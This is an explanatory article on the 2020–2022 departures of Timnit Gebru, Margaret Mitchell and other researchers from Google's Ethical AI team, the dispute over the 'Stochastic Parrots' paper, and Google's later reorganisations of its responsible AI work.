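# The departures from Google's Ethical AI team after Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, 2021–2022

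## What was Google's Ethical AI team, and how did it lose its leaders?

Google's Ethical AI team had about a dozen researchers who studied the social harms of artificial intelligence. It was part of Google Brain, the company's deep-learning research group, which then belonged to Google Research, the division Jeff Dean ran. Margaret Mitchell founded the team in 2017, and Timnit Gebru became its co-lead in 2018. Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021 over her handling of company files. Samy Bengio, who had managed both Gebru and Mitchell, resigned that April. Alex Hanna and Dylan Baker left in 2022 for the research institute Gebru had set up.

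### The team and its work

Mitchell came to Google from Microsoft in 2016. At Microsoft she had worked on an app that described the world aloud to blind people, and she had noticed one of her systems labelling a pale-skinned figure a "person" and a dark-skinned one a "Black person". *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021), a WIRED article, traces her move to failures of this kind. She spent much of her early time at Google meeting other teams and offering to help them. In 2017 two colleagues asked her to become their manager, which was the start of the Ethical AI team, according to Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*. Hanna, then a researcher on the team, told Bloomberg that it existed because Mitchell had pushed for it, not because Google was generous.

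Gebru joined in September 2018. She was already well known for a study with Joy Buolamwini, then a student at MIT, showing that commercial software for guessing gender from photographs was nearly perfect on white men and highly inaccurate on Black women. She had also co-founded Black in AI, a network for Black researchers. Several women who had worked at Google Brain warned her against the job, and she took it only after Mitchell offered to share the leadership.

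The two leaders persuaded executives to let them hire sociologists and anthropologists alongside the usual computer scientists. Gebru told MIT Technology Review (2020) that for one such search, the team advertised openly and read the 300 applications by hand, so that recruiters would not screen out particular groups of people. It hired two applicants.

The team's best-known product was the model card, which Mitchell, Gebru and seven collaborators introduced in January 2019. A model card is a short document that accompanies an AI model and describes when the model works well and when it is likely to fail. Model cards built on Gebru's earlier proposal for documenting data sets, which she had based on the data sheets that electrical engineers expect with every component. Google's cloud computing division used model cards to show customers, for example, how well its face-detection software performed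 on different kinds of images.

The team also had some influence on what Google sold. Microsoft and Amazon had for years offered face recognition for almost any purpose, including policing. Simonite reports that Google, with the team's help, settled on a much narrower service that recognised only public figures, and offered it only to media companies it had vetted. That choice left potential revenue to competitors. Google did not regularly assign engineers to this kind of work, so Mitchell sometimes wrote the code for product teams herself. Google's other groups working on what it called responsible AI had closer ties to its business priorities. The Ethical AI team worked on a wider range of questions, and some of its members asked in print whether the industry should be building systems at such scale at all.

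### The chain of command

Gebru and Mitchell both reported to Bengio, a Google Brain veteran who managed hundreds of researchers. Both women regarded him as an ally. Bengio's manager in November 2020 was Megan Kacholia, a vice president in Google Research (Grant, Eidelson and Bass, 2021, *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group*). Dean, who headed the division, was above Kacholia.

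This reporting line had grown longer since Gebru joined. Simonite describes Dean as Gebru's boss's boss in late 2018, but two years later Kacholia held that position. Kacholia gave the order to withdraw the paper, and Dean later wrote that the two of them had made the decision. Bengio seems to have mainly relayed messages, and Gebru said that her superiors had bypassed him when they ended her employment.

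### Trouble before the paper

Relations between the team's leaders and Google's management were already poor by then. More than a dozen current and former employees and academic researchers, most of them unnamed, told Bloomberg that the trouble went back at least two years.

In the autumn of 2018 Gebru and a colleague told their superiors that another institution had received complaints of sexual harassment against a man in Dean's group. Several people told Bloomberg that about a month later Dean put the man in charge of a significant new research initiative. Dean fired him in July 2019, for what people familiar with the matter called "leadership issues". Google said it began investigating as soon as it received the reports, and that many of the accounts given to Bloomberg were inaccurate.

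Promotion was a second grievance. At a meeting with Dean in late 2018, Mitchell said that vague complaints to human resources about her personality had kept her from being promoted. Dean doubted that her treatment had to do with her sex, according to people familiar with the conversation, and he disputed that Google systematically placed women in lower positions than they deserved.

The earlier dispute closest to the one over the language-model paper was also about research. In the spring of 2020, Gebru wanted to use a public data set from Waymo, Google's sister company, which develops self-driving cars, to test whether pedestrians' skin tone affected how well the software detected them. Google's lawyers told the researchers to talk to Waymo first. Waymo's staff asked why they were interested in skin colour and what they planned to do with the results, and the work could proceed only after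 months of meetings. A Waymo spokeswoman said the company wanted any conclusions to be "reliable, meaningful and accurate". Gebru also told MIT Technology Review that communications and policy staff had weakened some of the team's earlier results by objecting to particular wording. She expected the same treatment for the language-model paper, so the order to withdraw it entirely surprised her.

### The Stochastic Parrots paper and Gebru's exit

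In September 2020, Gebru and Mitchell learned that 40 Google employees had met to discuss the future of large language models without inviting anyone from their team. That month, Gebru wrote to Emily Bender, a linguistics professor at the University of Washington, and the two agreed to write about the technology's risks. Mitchell, three other members of the team, and one of Bender's students joined them. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* takes its title from the idea that a large language model repeats patterns of words, as a parrot does, without understanding what they mean.

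The authors ran no new experiments. They surveyed existing research and drew four risks from it, which MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarised from a draft:

- Training the models uses a great deal of energy and money. One estimate that the authors cited put the emissions from training a version of BERT, the Google model that helps run its search engine, at nearly those of a return flight between New York and San Francisco. The benefits go mostly to rich organisations, while climate change hits marginalised communities hardest.
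- Developers gather more text from the internet than anyone can check, so abusive language gets in and people with little presence online drop out.
- Money and effort flow to ever larger models and away from work on smaller, carefully chosen data sets or on systems that might actually understand language.
- Fluent text fools people, which makes the models useful for misinformation and makes their honest mistakes dangerous.

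Gebru had told Google's communications department about the project, and when she mentioned it to Dean, he said he would learn from reading it. On 7 October she submitted the paper for publication review, the internal approval Google's researchers need before sending work outside the company. Google approved it a day later, according to Vice. The authors then submitted the paper to FAccT, the main academic conference on AI ethics.

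A week before Thanksgiving, Kacholia called Gebru to a video meeting at a few hours' notice and gave her until 27 November to retract the paper or remove the Google authors' names. Bengio was allowed to read Gebru a document containing the objections, but not to send it to her. According to Gebru's recollection and her notes from the time, its unnamed authors complained that the paper treated its topics "casually" and painted too bleak a picture. Gebru replied with six pages of answers and questions. The following Monday, Kacholia responded by asking her to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or removed the names.

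On 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In the first, she told Kacholia she would take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for later work. Otherwise she would leave after she had time to settle her team. She sent the second to an internal mailing list for women in Google Brain and their allies, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices" and telling her colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because they made no difference. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces the second email in full, along with the message Dean sent to staff two days later.

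Kacholia replied on 2 December that Google would not meet the conditions. She wrote that Gebru's employment should end sooner than Gebru had proposed, because parts of the email to the list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Gebru, who was on holiday, first heard the news from one of her staff.

Google has maintained ever since that she resigned. "They're saying I resigned, but I obviously didn't," Gebru told NPR (2020). Gebru had said she would leave if Google did not meet her conditions, and Alabama Public Radio reported that she had offered to discuss "a last date" with her manager. But she had not set a date, and Google chose one, citing her conduct in a different email. Google would not have needed to give that reason if it were only accepting a resignation, so "firing" seems the better description of how her employment ended.

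The first of Dean's two objections was about timing. Google required two weeks for review, and the authors had shared the paper only a day before the conference's deadline. They do not seem to have disputed that they gave one day's notice. Gebru replied that she had warned the public relations and policy staff before she started writing, had sent the paper to more than 30 researchers, and in two months had heard nothing from those staff except requests for updates. Several researchers told Bloomberg that Google did not enforce the two-week rule evenly. Someone at Google had also approved the submission.

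Dean's second objection was that "Stochastic Parrots" left out too much relevant research, in particular newer work on making models more efficient and less biased. The paper cited 128 works, and Bender said she was open to adding more. The draft that MIT Technology Review obtained mentioned several efforts to shrink the models and measure their bias, but described them as insufficient. Dean may still have been right that it omitted particular recent papers, but that was an odd reason to suppress it. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote that reviewers had always checked his own submissions for sensitive disclosures and never for the quality of the literature review. Academics usually settle a complaint about missing citations by revising the paper, and FAccT's own reviewers accepted this one.

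It remains unclear who first decided that the paper had to be withdrawn, and why. According to Simonite, Google explained the secrecy by saying that managers feared Gebru would spread their feedback around the company.

### Mitchell's dismissal

By mid-December more than 2,600 Google employees had signed a petition against Gebru's removal, and her team had sent the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a list of demands. Mitchell, now the sole lead, publicly criticised the company and wrote that racism and sexism were behind the firing.

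In January 2021 she lost access to her corporate account. Google told Axios, whose *Scoop* (2021) broke the story, that its security systems had locked the account automatically after detecting that it had "exfiltrated thousands of files" and shared them with several external accounts. The Alphabet Workers Union, to which Mitchell belonged, treated the lock-out as retaliation. In the Alabama-free|

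## What did the reorganisation under Marian Croak change?

On 16 December 2020, two weeks after Gebru's exit, Hanna sent Pichai a letter on behalf of the Ethical AI team, titled "The future of Ethical AI at Google". The researchers wrote that their work must be able to "contest the company's short-term interests and immediate revenue agendas" (Eidelson and Bergen, 2020, *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher*). The team no longer trusted Kacholia, who it said had gone around Bengio to fire Gebru. It wanted Google to remove Kacholia from its chain of command and offer Gebru a more senior job.

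Other news organisations obtained the letter and reported more of its contents. Reuters' *Google staff demand exec step aside after ethicist's firing* lists demands for an explanation of the dismissal, open reviews of staff papers and an investigation into how Google handled complaints about working conditions. CNN's *Tensions in Google's ethical AI group increase* adds a demand for a public commitment to research integrity. According to NPR's *Google AI Team Demands Ousted Black Researcher Be Rehired And Promoted*, the team also asked Google to stop describing Gebru's exit as a resignation and not to punish anyone who had supported her. The researchers wrote that Google's managers often "harm and marginalize workers without outright firing them".

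On 18 February 2021, Google moved the team under a new executive, Marian Croak. The next day, Dean sent staff a memo that closed the inquiry Pichai had announced in December. Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021) reported that Google would not say what the inquiry had found.

| What the team asked for | What Google did |
|---|---|
| Take Kacholia out of the team's reporting line | Did so in February 2021 |
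| Offer Gebru a job at a higher level | Did not bring her back |
| Have Dean and Kacholia apologise to Gebru | Dean apologised to staff for his handling of the exit, but not directly to Gebru |
| Stop calling the exit a resignation | Kept to its account that she had resigned |
| Explain the dismissal | Held an inquiry and kept the findings private |
| Open up paper reviews and commit publicly to research integrity | Promised clearer review rules |
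| Give managers racial literacy training | Planned a racial equity assessment and made diversity part of executives' evaluations |
| Investigate the handling of staff complaints | Gave human resources staff a role in sensitive exits and enlarged the team that works on retention |
| Punish nobody for supporting Gebru | Fired Mitchell, citing her handling of files |

Google gave the team what it had asked for only on the first demand. The evidence that it did so is the account of one person familiar with the changes, who spoke to Bloomberg for a report that Fortune carried.

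### Ten teams under one vice president

Croak had been a vice president at Google for six years. She was known for her engineering work on internet telephone calls, and her latest job was in site reliability, keeping Google's services running. *Marian Croak's vision for responsible AI at Google* (Hejazi Moghadam, 2021), a post on the company's blog, announced that she would lead a new centre of expertise within Google Research. Axios pointed out that none of her work related directly to ethical AI. Croak said on the blog that her doctoral dissertation had dealt with the social factors behind bias between groups. According to Fortune, she had also moderated a meeting a few days after Gebru's dismissal at which researchers and the company's network for Black employees faced Dean and Kacholia.

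Ten teams now reported to Croak, and she reported to Dean. Google did not list the teams in its announcement. KTVZ's *Google reshuffles AI team leadership after researcher's controversial departure*, a CNN story, describes them as working on ethics, fairness and accessibility, with the Ethical AI team among them. National Technology News' *Google appoints new responsible AI lead* mentions social good and fairness in health algorithms. Bloomberg's source added fairness researchers in machine learning, computer vision and language processing, and the engineers who built fairness products. The figure of ten is somewhat uncertain. A Google manager later recalled "five or six" teams at the start, while Google counted "dozens" in its report for 2021, probably because people used "team" for groups of different sizes.

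The reorganisation shortened the Ethical AI team's chain of command. The team had reported to Dean through Bengio and Kacholia, and now reported to him through Croak alone. The researchers were rid of Kacholia, the vice president they distrusted, but they also lost Bengio, the manager they regarded as an ally. Bengio kept some researchers in Google Brain with reduced responsibilities, according to Bloomberg's *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted* (2021). Dean, who had defended the order to withdraw the paper, remained at the top. His approval rating on diversity and inclusion among his own staff had fallen by 27 percentage points in a year, to 62%, according to internal poll data that Bloomberg saw.

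News of the reorganisation did further damage because Bloomberg published it late on 17 February, before Google had told the team. Several members told VentureBeat that they had learned of the change from the press (*Google fires Ethical AI lead Margaret Mitchell*), and one complained of being "the last to know about a massive reorganisation" (Silicon Republic, *Google VP Marian Croak named head of responsible AI research*). Mitchell, still locked out of her account, found out the same way. "It seems I've been completely erased and my team taken," she wrote on Twitter (reproduced in Android Central, *Google hopes appointing a Black woman to lead its AI teams*, 2021).

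Croak's appointment hurt Gebru, who told VentureBeat that she had admired and confided in Croak and now saw her "legitimizing" what Dean and his subordinates had done. On Twitter, Gebru objected that Google was treating Black women "as if we're all interchangeable". Croak reportedly told staff on 18 February that she respected Gebru and that what had happened to her was unfortunate.

In an interview on the company blog, Croak said she wanted people to have the conversation "in a more diplomatic way, perhaps, than we're having it now", a remark that drew particular attention. She was talking about the whole field of responsible AI, where researchers disagreed over whose definition of fairness or safety to use. The remark was mild in that context, but it did not address the team's complaint. The researchers had asked who could order a paper withdrawn and on what grounds, which had little to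 do with definitions.

Croak was more direct at a staff meeting on 19 February. "Please hold me fully responsible for trying to turn around that situation," she said, according to Reuters' *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals*. She warned that it would take time to address the researchers' concerns. Google fired Mitchell the same day. Two months later the team still had no new leaders, though managers had said they would find replacements at some point. "It still feels like we're in a holding pattern," Hanna told Bloomberg that April. Some researchers elsewhere in responsible AI were more hopeful about their prospects at the company.

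### Dean's personnel changes

Dean wrote in his memo of 19 February that human resources specialists would review "sensitive" departures and that Google would more than double the number of people working on retention. CNN's *Google rethinks how it handles 'sensitive' employee exits* and Deccan Herald's *Google to evaluate executive performance on diversity, inclusion* reported that diversity and inclusion would count in the performance evaluations of executives at vice president level and above. Axios reported that part of these executives' pay would depend on it. The two accounts are compatible if evaluations affect pay, but the first is better supported.

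Dean also promised to clarify how Google reviewed sensitive research. At that day's staff meeting, Maggie Johnson, the research division's chief operating officer, announced that a consulting firm would carry out the first assessment of racial equity across the organisation. She expected recommendations "that are going to be pretty hard".

Dean wrote in the memo, "I understand we could have and should have handled this situation with more sensitivity," and said he was sorry. Bloomberg noted that he did not apologise directly to Gebru. She replied on Twitter that Google had fired her for asking for things and, three months later, was proposing to do some of them without holding anyone accountable. An unnamed employee told CNN that the memo was "a non-apology". Hanna had written a day earlier that there was "zero accountability" for the events since December.

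Gebru's point seems fair but incomplete. Someone in human resources reading her case before Kacholia's email went out might have prevented the worst of it, and Google's new rule provided for roughly that. But the rule could not show who had made the decision about the paper, or why.

Google reported in its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) that it had carried out part of this: it had appointed the specialists for exits, more than doubled the retention team and updated its research review. It introduced these changes with the words "after a prominent researcher left Google" and did not name Gebru. What happened to the diversity measures is less clear. In February 2025 Google told staff that it would no longer set "aspirational hiring goals" for underrepresented groups, according to HR Grapevine's *Google ends diversity hiring targets in latest DEI U-turn* (2025). That decision concerned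 hiring, so it does not show whether executives' evaluations still take diversity into account.

### The promise of 200 researchers

On 11 May 2021 Croak told a Wall Street Journal event that Google would double her team to 200 researchers in the coming years. Pichai had also committed to raising the operating budget of a team that checked code and products for harm and discrimination, according to Kanebridge News' reprint of the Journal's report, *Google Plans To Double AI Ethics Research Staff*. Croak called the departures a tragedy and said she had taken the job because she thought she could bring some stability.

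Google gave no timetable or budget figure. Tech Brew's *What on earth are they doing?* (2021) collected reactions, including one from a team member who said the plan was news to her. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute and an organiser of the 2018 Google walkout, said Google was promising to double a group it had "just very publicly decimated". She expected it to hire people who would not ask awkward questions. Baker, still an engineer on the team, thought adding staff was "nothing but posturing" as long as executives could block or fire anyone they found threatening.

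The published figures do not show whether Google kept its promise to double Croak's team to 200, and they count different groups of people. The promise implies that the team started with about 100. Yet in April 2021 a Google spokesman told Bloomberg that "hundreds of people" worked on responsible AI, which was already at least as many as Croak's target. He must have been including staff well outside her organisation. Google's report for 2021 described her team as "growing to 200 experts", which does not make clear how close it was to that number.

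The next figure is from March 2022, when Jana (2022) wrote in *Lift as you lead*, a post on Google's blog, that Croak's organisation and Responsible Innovation had "more than 200 people" combined. Responsible Innovation, led by Jen Gennai, set internal policy and carried out ethical assessments. It had about 30 people in January 2024, according to unnamed sources in WIRED's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. If it was about that size two years earlier, Croak's organisation would have had at least 170 people, well over 100.

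That estimate depends on several things nobody outside Google can check. Gennai's team may have been larger in 2022. Croak had promised researchers, while the later figures cover "experts" and "people", who could be engineers, designers or managers. Google could also have raised the total by transferring existing teams rather than hiring. At some point it also moved the accessibility team out to another part of the company.

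In June 2022 Google declined to give any numbers for Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022). Croak said in a statement that her teams were still growing. Hanna, who had left in February, said of the doubling, "That definitely hasn't happened." She was in a good position to see changes around her, though perhaps not to count the whole organisation, and she had left only nine months after the promise. Since Croak had spoken of the coming years, Google could have been well short of 200 in 2022 without breaking its promise. It could also have reached 200 without addressing Baker's objection.

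### Influence over products

For the same article, Tech Brew asked current and former staff what the first year had achieved. Tulsee Doshi, head of product for the new organisation, said that a single leadership had given responsible AI a clearer mission and more visibility at the top of Google, and that teams that used to work separately could now agree on goals. Her best example was that Google was building tools to automate more of the work of producing model cards, which the Ethical AI team had invented, and their equivalents for data sets.

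Blake Lemoine, a senior engineer in the organisation, thought Google was "heading in the right direction", but said that product groups such as Search, Ads and YouTube did not have to get ethics reviews from his colleagues. The researchers had to persuade these groups that ethics would make a product better, and if they failed, the product went ahead anyway. Some teams, including YouTube, did seek advice, usually because they heard from customers when things went wrong, but Lemoine regarded them as exceptions. That same month, he said Google had put him on paid leave.

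Hanna and Baker were more critical. Hanna said the scope of responsible AI work had not grown. Baker saw little incentive for product teams to change anything on ethical grounds, and felt a push to keep research as just research. Baker said more money for the team was "not changing the power dynamics at all", because Google could still fire everyone the next day.

Doshi worked for Google and had reason to be positive, while Hanna and Baker had by then joined Gebru's institute. Their accounts conflict little, however, on the central fact that researchers lacked the power to stop a launch. Doshi described better coordination and better tools, neither of which provides that power. Lemoine liked the direction things were taking but agreed with Baker that researchers lacked it, and his agreement counts for more than either side's general verdict.

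Google had bodies with authority over products, but they were outside Croak's organisation. Its report for 2021 describes a council of senior executives that ruled on the hardest cases. That year the council decided that research on large language models could continue "cautiously", but that Google should not launch one without a full review against its AI Principles, the ethical charter it had published in 2018. Review committees in the cloud computing division had led Google to pause custom AI products for judging creditworthiness. Lemoine's description therefore fits Croak's organisation but would be misleading about Google as a whole.

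Croak's staff could still affect a product when its developers involved them. She told the Journal about software that detects abnormal heart rhythms from a fingertip held to an Android phone. The ethics team had helped find that the tests produced more errors for people with darker skin, and the developers had to deal with this before release. The original team had tried to get this kind of result in its Waymo study.

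### From 2023 to 2026

The structure that Google set up in 2021 lasted about three years. In 2023 the company merged Google Brain with DeepMind, its London-based AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind. In January 2024 Gennai suddenly left her post, and Google broke up her team, moving 90% of the staff into trust and safety, the department that fights abuse of its services, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. The other 10% stayed where they were, and WIRED's sources knew of no layoffs. A spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but declined to give details, according to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*.

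That April, Pichai told employees in *Building for our AI future* that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research, Croak's side of the work, would join Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams had recently moved to trust and safety. The South China Morning Post reported in *Google consolidates teams with aim to create AI products faster* that responsible AI teams "across the business" would go to Google DeepMind, a broader move than Pichai announced.

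Pichai's reason for the move was similar to the complaint of Baker and Lemoine, who had both described a research group too far from the people who made the products. Working alongside the model builders might give the researchers more say, but the move also put them inside the division whose main job is to build those models. Pichai did not mention any power to delay a release in his note.

It is unclear how much of Croak's organisation moved. Pichai named neither it nor her, and she has kept a similar job. TIME's *Marian Croak* (2026), which disclosed the magazine's technology partnership with Google, still gave her title in August 2026 as vice president of Responsible AI and Human Centered Technology. NCWIT (2026), an American organisation that promotes women in computing, used the same title in an award notice, but its *Marian Rogers Croak* calls her vice president of Human Centered AI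 and Foundational ML. "Foundational ML" is close to the name of a field that Pichai left with Google Research in 2024, so she may have stayed there when some of her teams went to Google DeepMind.

Dean no longer works at Google. In 2026, Pichai and Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that he was leaving after 27 years to start a company for research in machine learning, science and engineering, with Google as a founding investor.

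## Who left afterwards, and what reasons did they give?

The press linked five resignations from Google between January 2021 and February 2022 to the firings. The engineers David Baker and Vinesh Kannan, and later Alex Hanna and Dylan Baker of the Ethical AI team, explained their decisions publicly, and all four objected to how Google had treated Gebru. Samy Bengio, the most senior of the five, gave no such reason when he resigned, but unnamed sources told Reuters that the firings had influenced him.

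### David Baker and Vinesh Kannan

David Baker, a director of engineering who worked on trust and safety, left Google on 19 January 2021 after more than 16 years there. In a letter dated 5 January, he wrote that Gebru's departure had "extinguished my desire to continue as a Googler", according to *Two Google employees quit over AI researcher Timnit Gebru's exit*, a CNN story published by KEYT. He also wrote that Google had hired well over 100,000 people since he joined and still had "a diversity problem". He told CNN that trying to improve the company's culture had exhausted him.

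In passages that The Next Web (2021) published, he also wrote that losing a prominent Black researcher over a paper critical of Google's technology undermined his efforts to build products people could trust and his support for diversity.

Kannan, a software engineer, left on 2 February 2021 and explained why on Twitter the next day. When he started at Google, he wrote down a "red line" that would make him leave: retaliation against a teammate who stood up for something he believed in. He said Google had crossed it twice, with Gebru and with April Curley, a Black recruiter. Curley said Google had fired her after she repeatedly pushed it to hire qualified Black graduates. Google disputed her account. According to Reuters' *Two Google engineers resign over firing of AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru*, Google declined to comment on the two resignations but pointed to earlier statements that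 it was trying to regain employees' trust.

David Baker and Kannan both gave their reasons in their own words, so there is little doubt about why they left. But Baker worked in another part of the company, and no report places Kannan on the Ethical AI team. Their statements are much weaker evidence of what had happened to Gebru.

### Samy Bengio

Simonite reports that Bengio and Dean talked to Gebru at the first Black in AI workshop, in December 2017, and suggested she consider joining their group at Google. Bengio said Google did not consult him before it ended her employment three years later.

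That month he wrote on Facebook, "I stand by you, Timnit," in a post quoted by NBC Boston, and added that he and his team were stunned and trying to make sense of what had happened. The post is the best evidence of what he thought of the dismissal, but he wrote it four months before he resigned, and he doesn't mention leaving in any of the passages that the press quoted.

When Croak took over the Ethical AI team from Bengio in February 2021, she told staff that the company wanted managers who could focus fully on the subject, which had been just a small part of what he was supporting, according to Reuters' *Google AI scientist Bengio resigns after colleagues' firings*. Bengio managed hundreds of researchers, according to Bloomberg's *Apple Hires Scientist Bengio, Who Left Google in Wake of AI Woes* (2021), so the team was a small part of his job by headcount. Losing it would therefore not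 have shrunk his job much, and Bloomberg did not say what other responsibilities he lost.

Bengio announced his resignation on 6 April in an email to staff, which he called one of the most difficult he could think of sending. He said he was leaving to pursue "other exciting opportunities". He did not mention Gebru or Mitchell, but wrote that he had learned how difficult and important it was to organise a large team to promote goals including ambitious research and "diversity and inclusion". That could allude to the firings, or it could equally be an ordinary farewell from a manager who cared about the subject. Le Roux, the Google researcher in Montreal, told Reuters that Bengio had created a space where everyone felt welcome.

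"People familiar with the matter" told Reuters that the firings influenced Bengio's decision to resign. Reuters did not say how many people these were or how they knew. Google confirmed the resignation and the email, and Bengio did not respond to requests for comment.

Samy Bengio's last day at Google was 28 April 2021, and on 3 May Apple said it had hired him. Two unnamed sources expected him to lead a new AI research unit there, according to Reuters' *Apple hires ex-Google AI scientist who resigned after colleagues' firings* (2021). He reported to John Giannandrea, Apple's head of machine learning, who had come from Google in 2018. Apple declined to describe the role.

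Bengio may have left in protest, because his job had shrunk, or for a better offer, and these motives overlap. Google cut his responsibilities in a reorganisation that followed the dispute over Gebru, so even if he left because of the smaller job, the dispute played a part. Apple announced his hiring five days after his last day at Google, which suggests that he had the new job, or was close to having it, before he left. The timing does not show whether he started looking because of the firings or would have gone to Apple anyway.

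The firings seem likely to have played some part in Bengio's decision to leave, given what he wrote in December and what Reuters' sources said in April, but how large a part is unknown. He does not appear to have explained the decision publicly since. His biography for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, lists Google and then Apple without giving a reason for the move (ICLR's *Samy Bengio*).

### Alex Hanna's argument

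Hanna's last day was 2 February 2022, 14 months after Gebru's exit. The next day she became director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), the non-profit Gebru had founded in December 2021. The previous summer, Gebru had told Simonite that researchers needed an alternative to being paid by the US defence department or Google. AlgorithmWatch's *Rethinking AI As Community Work* (2022), an interview with Hanna, describes DAIR's aim as countering big technology companies' influence on AI research and development.

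Hanna published a long letter on the day she left. The Tech Workers Coalition, a labour-organising group, reprinted it with Dylan Baker's in *An Ethical Google, and Other Fairy Tales* (Hanna and Baker, 2022). Her plainest statement of motive was "I am quitting because I'm tired." She said the Ethical AI team was one of the most inclusive she had ever worked on, in spite of Google's culture. Hanna is a sociologist, and most of the letter tries to explain what kind of organisation would produce experiences like hers.

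She started from the theory of the racialised organisation, which she credited to the sociologists Melissa Wooten, Lucius Couloute and Victor Ray. According to this theory, an organisation can favour white people through its ordinary procedures for hiring, paying and promoting staff, even if its written rules never mention race. For example, managers can enforce a rule more strictly for some groups than for others.

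Hanna argued that Google was a "white tech organization" in this sense, and that it maintained white supremacy behind an appearance of neutrality. She seems to have meant a pattern of advantage built into the company's procedures, rather than openly held racist beliefs. She said the same of Meta, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, and of research centres such as OpenAI and the Allen Institute for AI.

The pattern is hard to see from outside when the rules look neutral. To explain how people come to see it, Hanna drew on Sara Ahmed, a feminist scholar who studies what happens to people who make complaints. Someone who complains learns who makes decisions, who can stall them and which unwritten rules apply. Hanna concluded that complainants come to understand an institution's racial workings much better than its administrators do.

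She counted informal grievances shared between colleagues as complaints, along with formal complaints to human resources. She thought it was a mistake to look only for a racist or sexist individual behind each complaint, as US anti-discrimination law tends to do. A complaint could also show how the organisation's procedures worked.

Her examples from Google were:

- Performance reviews did not account for the extra care work that had fallen on women during the pandemic.
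- Hiring committees resisted candidates of colour, and lower-level managers could not hold the committees to account.
- Dean said Gebru's paper had not gone through the proper approval process, but Google did not hold other researchers to the same standard.
- Google Research's management had never recruited a Black woman as a research scientist before Gebru.
- At a staff meeting about Google's annual workplace survey, an executive said that Google Research had too few Black women to report how dissatisfied they were without risking their anonymity.

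Hanna ended by advising technology workers to keep complaining, listen to other people's complaints, work out for themselves how their institutions operated, and download Signal, an encrypted messaging app. She thought sharing complaints could help workers organise as well as reveal what was wrong. She also asked social scientists and campaigners to study technology companies as racialised organisations.

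The last two examples are the easiest for Google to check, because it has the hiring records and survey results. KEYT reported that Black people made up 3.7% of Google's workforce in the company's diversity report for 2020. That figure makes both claims plausible but does not confirm either, because it covers the whole company and both sexes.

Hanna also wrote in the letter that she had been in rooms where senior managers "yelled defensively" when she and her colleagues pointed out harm that Google's products were doing to a marginalised group. This is a first-hand account, but she did not name the managers, the products or the group, so outsiders cannot check it.

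Whether all this amounts to white supremacy is a matter of interpretation, and some of the examples support that description better than others. The care work example, as she describes it, has more to do with sex than race. The small number of Black women in Google Research could reflect biased recruitment or a shortage of applicants, which technology companies have often given as the explanation. Curley's account is evidence against a shortage, since she said she had been urging Google to hire qualified Black graduates. Figures on who applied and whom Google rejected would be better evidence than either the companies' explanation or Curley's account.

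An unnamed Google researcher gave Simonite a rival account of Gebru's case, saying that her behaviour was "very far outside the norm" and that some people avoided her for fear of arguments about race and gender. The researcher cited a dispute on a mailing list in the summer of 2020. Gebru had posted a warning that new text-generation systems could produce racist and sexist language, and then criticised colleagues for ignoring it. Gebru did not deny that the argument became heated, but said it had forced people to pay attention to how Google treated her and other women.

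This anecdote is consistent with both accounts. If Hanna is right, managers will tend to see people who complain about racism as difficult, so she would expect to hear stories like this one. A better test would be whether Google was more patient with white men who argued just as fiercely or submitted papers just as late.

Google did not respond to any of these points. A spokesperson told Engadget that the company appreciated Hanna's and Baker's contributions, was expanding its research on responsible AI, and wanted people of different views and backgrounds to "do their best work" (*Two more AI ethics researchers follow Timnit Gebru out of Google*, 2022).

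Hanna later applied the argument to technology, telling the podcast The Good Robot that a product will probably take on the biases of the organisation that makes it, though it may not take on those of the individuals who build it. Her letter had made a similar connection, though nearly all its evidence came from the workplace.

### Dylan Baker's letter

Dylan Baker wrote less about theory and more about how an optimistic employee lost faith in Google. Baker joined in 2017 through the Engineering Residency, a programme for new graduates in computer science and related fields. The residents, an unusually diverse group, did a version of a new graduate's engineering job for lower pay and on a fixed term, and had a year to prove they deserved to stay. Baker saw this as a way to undervalue people from marginalised groups while calling it an opportunity. Google had since "more or less discontinued"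 the programme, which Baker credited to organising by residents.

After getting a permanent job in Google Research, Baker heard managers talk earnestly about diversity, but the make-up of new hires looked the same every year. Most of the work Google rewarded dealt with ethical problems only superficially. Baker called much of it "disability dongles", a term for clever gadgets that designers make for disabled people without finding out what they need.

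The free food and other perks also made Baker uncomfortable, because they separated permanent staff from the temporary and contract workers who worked beside them. Employees liked to say that Google's impact on the world was driven by "us". According to Baker, that "us" left out more than half of Google's workers and had never included Gebru, Mitchell, Curley or the employees who opposed the company's military work.

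Baker's main complaint was that employees had lost whatever influence they once had. Baker's letter conceded that employees may have shaped the company when it was founded, but they were then a small and largely white group of Stanford graduates. In Baker's view, the leadership now saw no reason to let employees change the company's direction if that got in the way of growth. Baker thought Google had treated answering petitions and speaking openly at staff meetings as perks, and had decided they were no longer worth offering.

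There is some evidence of a change, though it probably came later than Baker's remark about the founding suggests. In 2018, when Baker was already at Google, the company said it would not renew Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, after employees pressed it to withdraw. Hanna and Baker told Bloomberg in 2022 that Google had become less willing to listen in recent years, and cited its renewed interest in Pentagon contracts. According to Engadget, they also said the dismissals had weighed heavily on them and that they wanted to work with Gebru again. The chance to join her at DAIR was therefore part of the reason they left.

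Baker still believed that technology could do good, and wrote warmly about the Ethical AI team and about organising with the Alphabet Workers Union.

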